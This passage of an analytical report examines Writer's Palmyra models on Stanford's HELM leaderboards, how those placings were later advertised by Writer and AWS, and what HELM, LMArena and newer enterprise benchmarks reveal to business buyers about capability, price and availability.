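Palmyra's result was impressive even without the "in production" category. Liang and colleagues described the Palmyra and Yi models as "perhaps unexpectedly strong despite being much smaller models". The best comparison is with Llama 2 (70B), which was almost the same size as X V3 but did not make Stanford HAI's top ten. Its mean win rate was therefore at most 0.68, against 0.82 for X V3. Palmyra X V2 may be more remarkable than X V3, since it came fourth with only 33 billion parameters, though Yi did about as well at a similar size.

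Writer compared Palmyra's 72 billion parameters with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which would make GPT-4 25 times as large. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, and in August 2023 Writer had called a similar figure "reported". Whatever GPT-4's exact size, Habib was right that "inference and cost matter to enterprises too" (inference means running a trained model). A smaller model is generally cheaper to run, and a company that wants to host a model itself may not be able to run a very large one.

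Customers who used Writer's own service saved much less than the difference in model size suggests. Writer later listed Palmyra X 003, probably the same model as X V3, at $7.50 per million input tokens and $22.50 per million output tokens. That was 25% less than GPT-4 Turbo, which launched at $10 and $30, according to TechRepublic. The saving was larger compared with the older GPT-4. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 Turbo cost a third as much as GPT-4 for input and half as much for output, which implies GPT-4 prices of $30 and $60. Palmyra therefore cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 for input and three eighths as much for output. For a customer with a large volume of routine work, that saving could easily have justified a somewhat lower score.

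## How the rankings were used later and what they tell a business buyer

Writer and Amazon were still advertising Palmyra's HELM placings in July 2026, mostly without giving their dates. The placings had some basis, but the oldest dated from December 2023, and HELM Lite had never tested much of the work a business would give Palmyra. A later Stanford test of Palmyra X5 on long documents is more useful to a buyer, though it also has gaps.

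### HELM placings in later sales material

Writer's product page for Palmyra X 003 was still online in July 2026, the month the company retired the model. On that page, Writer gave no date for the third place on HELM. It presented the first place in translation as a later win, although its January 2024 post had already reported it. Writer also used the translation result to promise "precise, culturally relevant translations" to global companies. HELM Lite tested translation only into English, so the result can't support that promise for a company that needs to translate English text into other languages.

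Writer's claim for X 004 was vaguer from the start. In October 2024 the company announced that the model had debuted in the top ten on HELM Lite, with 86.1%, and on HELM MMLU, Stanford's separate leaderboard for all 57 MMLU subjects, with 81.3%. Run files from Stanford CRFM (2024) show that X 004 was run on the medical test on 4 September 2024 for version 1.8.0 of HELM Lite. The files for version 1.9.0 are dated 18 October. A search found no record of the model's exact place in either version.

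Writer did not explain what the 86.1% measured. It is probably X 004's mean win rate, which can't be compared directly with X V3's 82% because HELM compared each model with a different set of models. VentureBeat took the HELM scores as signs of "strong general language understanding and reasoning abilities", which is more than a win rate can show.

The MMLU score is easier to interpret. It was about one percentage point below that of GPT-4 (0613), which scored 82.4% and which Writer had excluded from its "in production" ranking in January 2024.

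Later versions of the claim were less careful. *Palmyra X 004*, a Writer product page from January 2026, states in the present tense that the model "ranks in the world's top 10", but the scores it gives are from October 2024. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to Palmyra through its Bedrock service, made a stronger claim. Its page *Writer's Palmyra in Amazon Bedrock*, online in July 2026, describes the model as "Top ranked on Stanford HELM", almost the same phrase Writer had used in its own article about X 004. Many readers would take that to mean first place, but Writer's published figures support only a place in the top ten.

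When Writer launched X6 in August 2026, it cited its own evaluation and did not mention HELM. The evaluation was based on work Writer's customers do and covered nine capabilities, including retrieval, tool use and brand voice. X6 averaged 0.87 out of 1, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.86 and GPT-5.5 at 0.80.

These tasks are much closer to what Writer's customers need than school mathematics is. But Writer chose the tasks, ran the test and trained X6 to do well on the same nine capabilities. Its announcement did not include the number of tasks or a margin of error, so a lead of 0.01 over Opus is best treated as a tie.

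The case for X6 then rests on price, and the published prices for Opus 4.8 conflict. Writer's release lists $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while SiliconANGLE lists $3 and $15. The release gives those lower prices for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. X6 costs $2 and $8, so it is cheaper either way, but the saving on input is 87% by Writer's figures and 33% by SiliconANGLE's.

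### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

Other developers have stretched leaderboard results too. In a more serious case in April 2025, Meta entered a customised version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, which ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Meta had tuned this version to win those votes. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the version that Meta had released on Hugging Face, and changed its rules.

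A company that downloaded Llama 4 because of its LMArena ranking would have got a different model from the one ranked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's standing on LMArena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. There is no evidence that Writer gave Stanford a special version of Palmyra, although nobody outside Writer can confirm that X V3 and X 003 were identical. Writer was at fault for how it described its results. HELM Lite was also harder than LMArena to win with a pleasing style, because its software compared answers with a key or a reference text.

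### Palmyra X5 on Writer's test and Stanford's

Writer's and Stanford's results for X5 can be compared on OpenAI's MRCR, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the right passage in a very long conversation. The conversation contains several identical requests, such as "write a riddle about cars", each with a different answer. At the end, the model must reproduce one of the answers, such as the sixth riddle, preceded by a given string of characters. The score measures how similar the model's text is to the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is 0 if the string is missing.

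At the launch in April 2025, Writer (2025) reported 19.1% for X5 on the version with eight identical requests. Writer's *Palmyra X5*, a product page, adds 20.25% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 17.63% for GPT-4o. Writer published this comparison even though X5 scored below GPT-4.1, and argued that X5 was nearly as good for much less money.

Stanford's results followed in September 2025. Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, tested eleven models on five tasks with 100 items each and ranked them by mean score. These were the top five:

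| Place | Model | Mean score | MRCR | Questions needing one document | Questions needing several documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.214 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.208 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.216 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.256 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 5 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.215 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The other two tasks were multiple-choice questions about a novel and a summary of its plot.

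X5 came first on MRCR in Stanford's test, but GPT-4.1 had beaten it in Writer's. The two sets of figures may not be comparable. Stanford used only conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, though X5 accepts a million, and Writer did not say how long its conversations were. Longer conversations are generally harder. More identical requests also make the test harder, because they give a model more chances to pick the wrong one. Writer used eight, and Mai and Attia do not say how many they used.

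Chance could also explain the reversal. With only 100 items, the margin of error on the gap between 0.256 and 0.214 could be as much as 0.12, nearly three times the gap, so this is weak evidence that X5 is better than GPT-4.1 at the task. Mai and Attia pointed out that even the best model scored only 0.256, though the task is computationally simple.

X5's overall rank should be interpreted with similar care. Only 0.011 separates second place from fifth, so X5 was effectively level with three other models and clearly behind GPT-4.1. X5 also benefited from its MRCR result, without which Llama 4 Maverick would have ranked above it on the other four tasks.

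For a company that wants a model to search its files, the two right-hand columns of the table matter more than MRCR. They give scores for tasks in which the model had to answer a question from a large set of documents, most of them irrelevant. X5 scored 10 points lower than GPT-4.1 when the answer was in one document and 13 points lower when the model had to combine several. Writer had made X5's long context a main selling point, but Stanford did not test the remaining 872,000 tokens of it.

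### What Writer now discloses about its own tests

Writer's December 2025 transparency report, which Stanford CRFM scored and published, lists eight benchmarks that Writer used to test X5's capabilities. They include MRCR, graduate-level science questions, hard mathematics and programming, but no HELM leaderboard. Stanford gave Writer credit for publishing the scores.

Outsiders can't easily check those scores, because Writer does not release the code and prompts it used. Writer also reported that it had used a method published by Stanford to look for test questions in X5's training data, but it did not disclose how much overlap it found. Readers therefore can't tell whether memorization raised any of the scores.

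There is less information about safety. Writer named the risks it had considered, such as bias and misinformation, and gave thresholds for further action before a release. For example, it would block the model and test it further if more than 3% of responses were flagged as toxic. But it published no results for X5 against these thresholds. It named one outside organisation that had tested the model before release, the team behind the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use software tools. That team decides whether to publish its results, although Writer sees them first, and neither pays the other. Writer also hired an outside party to test for bias and other risks, but did not name it.

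### HELM since June 2026

HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software as time allows, and the code and existing leaderboards stay online. X6 came out ten weeks later, so Writer could not have received an official HELM ranking for it.

HELM's closure makes old rankings easier to misuse. On an active leaderboard, newer models push older ones down, so a buyer who looks up an old claim can see that it is out of date. Any place a Palmyra model held on HELM at the end of May 2026 is now permanent. A company that cites it should give the leaderboard, the version and the date.

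Checking a model's ranking will also become harder. Stanford CRFM warns that tests may break as developers change their systems or withdraw models, and Writer is about to withdraw X4 and X5. Anyone can still read the prompts and answers that Stanford published, or use the software to test a model privately.

### How close HELM was to business use

On its Palmyra page, AWS presents the HELM rankings as "demonstrating strong performance in real-world business applications". HELM Lite supports this only in part. It included legal interpretation and questions about a supplied passage, which both resemble office work. But apart from worked solutions to mathematics problems, the tasks required only short answers or translated sentences. HELM Lite had no conversations or open-ended instructions, and it did not measure safety.

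Those gaps are large for Writer's customers. Vanguard, one of the companies quoted at the X5 launch, uses Writer for content creation and knowledge management. HELM Lite did not test content creation. Its nearest equivalent to knowledge management was answering questions from a supplied passage, where X V3 was probably much less impressive than its third place suggests.

Some of the questions were also faulty. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a review judged 42% of the questions in GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, to be invalid. X V3 matched the answer key on 83% of its GSM8K questions, so it evidently gave the expected answer to many of the faulty ones. Faulty questions still make small differences between models' scores harder to trust.

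*Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) criticised frameworks such as HELM for having no benchmarks or metrics for enterprise problems, and brought together tests for finance, law, cybersecurity and sustainability. The criticism was a little too broad, since HELM Lite used five tasks from LegalBench, which the paper counts as an enterprise benchmark.

A general ranking can obscure large differences in how well a model does different business tasks. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) compared seven models on business tasks sorted by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering facts to creating text. All seven wrote well, with coherence scores between 0.84 and 0.97, and their summaries scored above 0.8 for relevance. But every model scored below 0.3 on factual questions that depended on a company's internal knowledge. A buyer who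 judged these models by the fluency of their writing would badly overestimate how much they knew about the business.

Newer benchmarks test agents, models connected to software that lets them use tools and complete jobs with several steps. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) took its tasks from real workplace sessions, many of which involved reading large files and producing a business document. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had the best score, 0.663. Scores were lower on tasks that relied on a company's own conventions.

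The results also depended on how well the model suited the software around it, so the same model could look weak in one product and strong in another. Claude models often worked by running scripts and fixing their mistakes. One agent program, Hermes, frequently blocked these actions until someone approved them, or cut off a long run before the model had written the document.

*OfficePrism* (2026) is designed to address this problem. It tests 14 models on 420 tasks across seven business functions, using five agent programs and two ways of giving a model access to its tools. This produces 124 separate results, whereas HELM Lite would have produced 14.

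### What a buyer would still need to find out

A company considering Palmyra would learn more from testing models on a few dozen of its own documents than from any of these rankings. Staff could write questions they already know the answers to, run each candidate model in the software they plan to use, and count both the right and wrong answers.

Tool use needs a separate test, because neither HELM Lite nor HELM Long Context covered it. Writer cited a score of 78.76% for X 004 on the Berkeley leaderboard and described it as nearly 20% ahead of its competitors. But in its article about the model, Writer called these "early results" and said the official listing was still to come.

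List prices give only a rough idea of cost. Writer's price per million input tokens fell from $7.50 for X 003 to $5 for X4 and $0.60 for X5. But an agent may use many more tokens than a chatbot to finish a job, and the software affects how many. Writer reported that a 2026 upgrade to its agent software cut the cost per task by an average of 41% across the models it tested, including other companies' models. The useful figure for a buyer is therefore the cost of a completed task, including the time staff spend correcting it.

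The buyer should also check which version it is getting and how long that version will be available. AWS advertises X5 with a context window of a million tokens, but its technical page, *Palmyra X5*, gives 128,000. A customer who chose X5 to read very long contracts could find that Bedrock rejects them. Writer will withdraw X4 on 14 December 2026, while AWS's *Palmyra X4*, a page for its European cloud, gives the retirement date as 9 March 2027.
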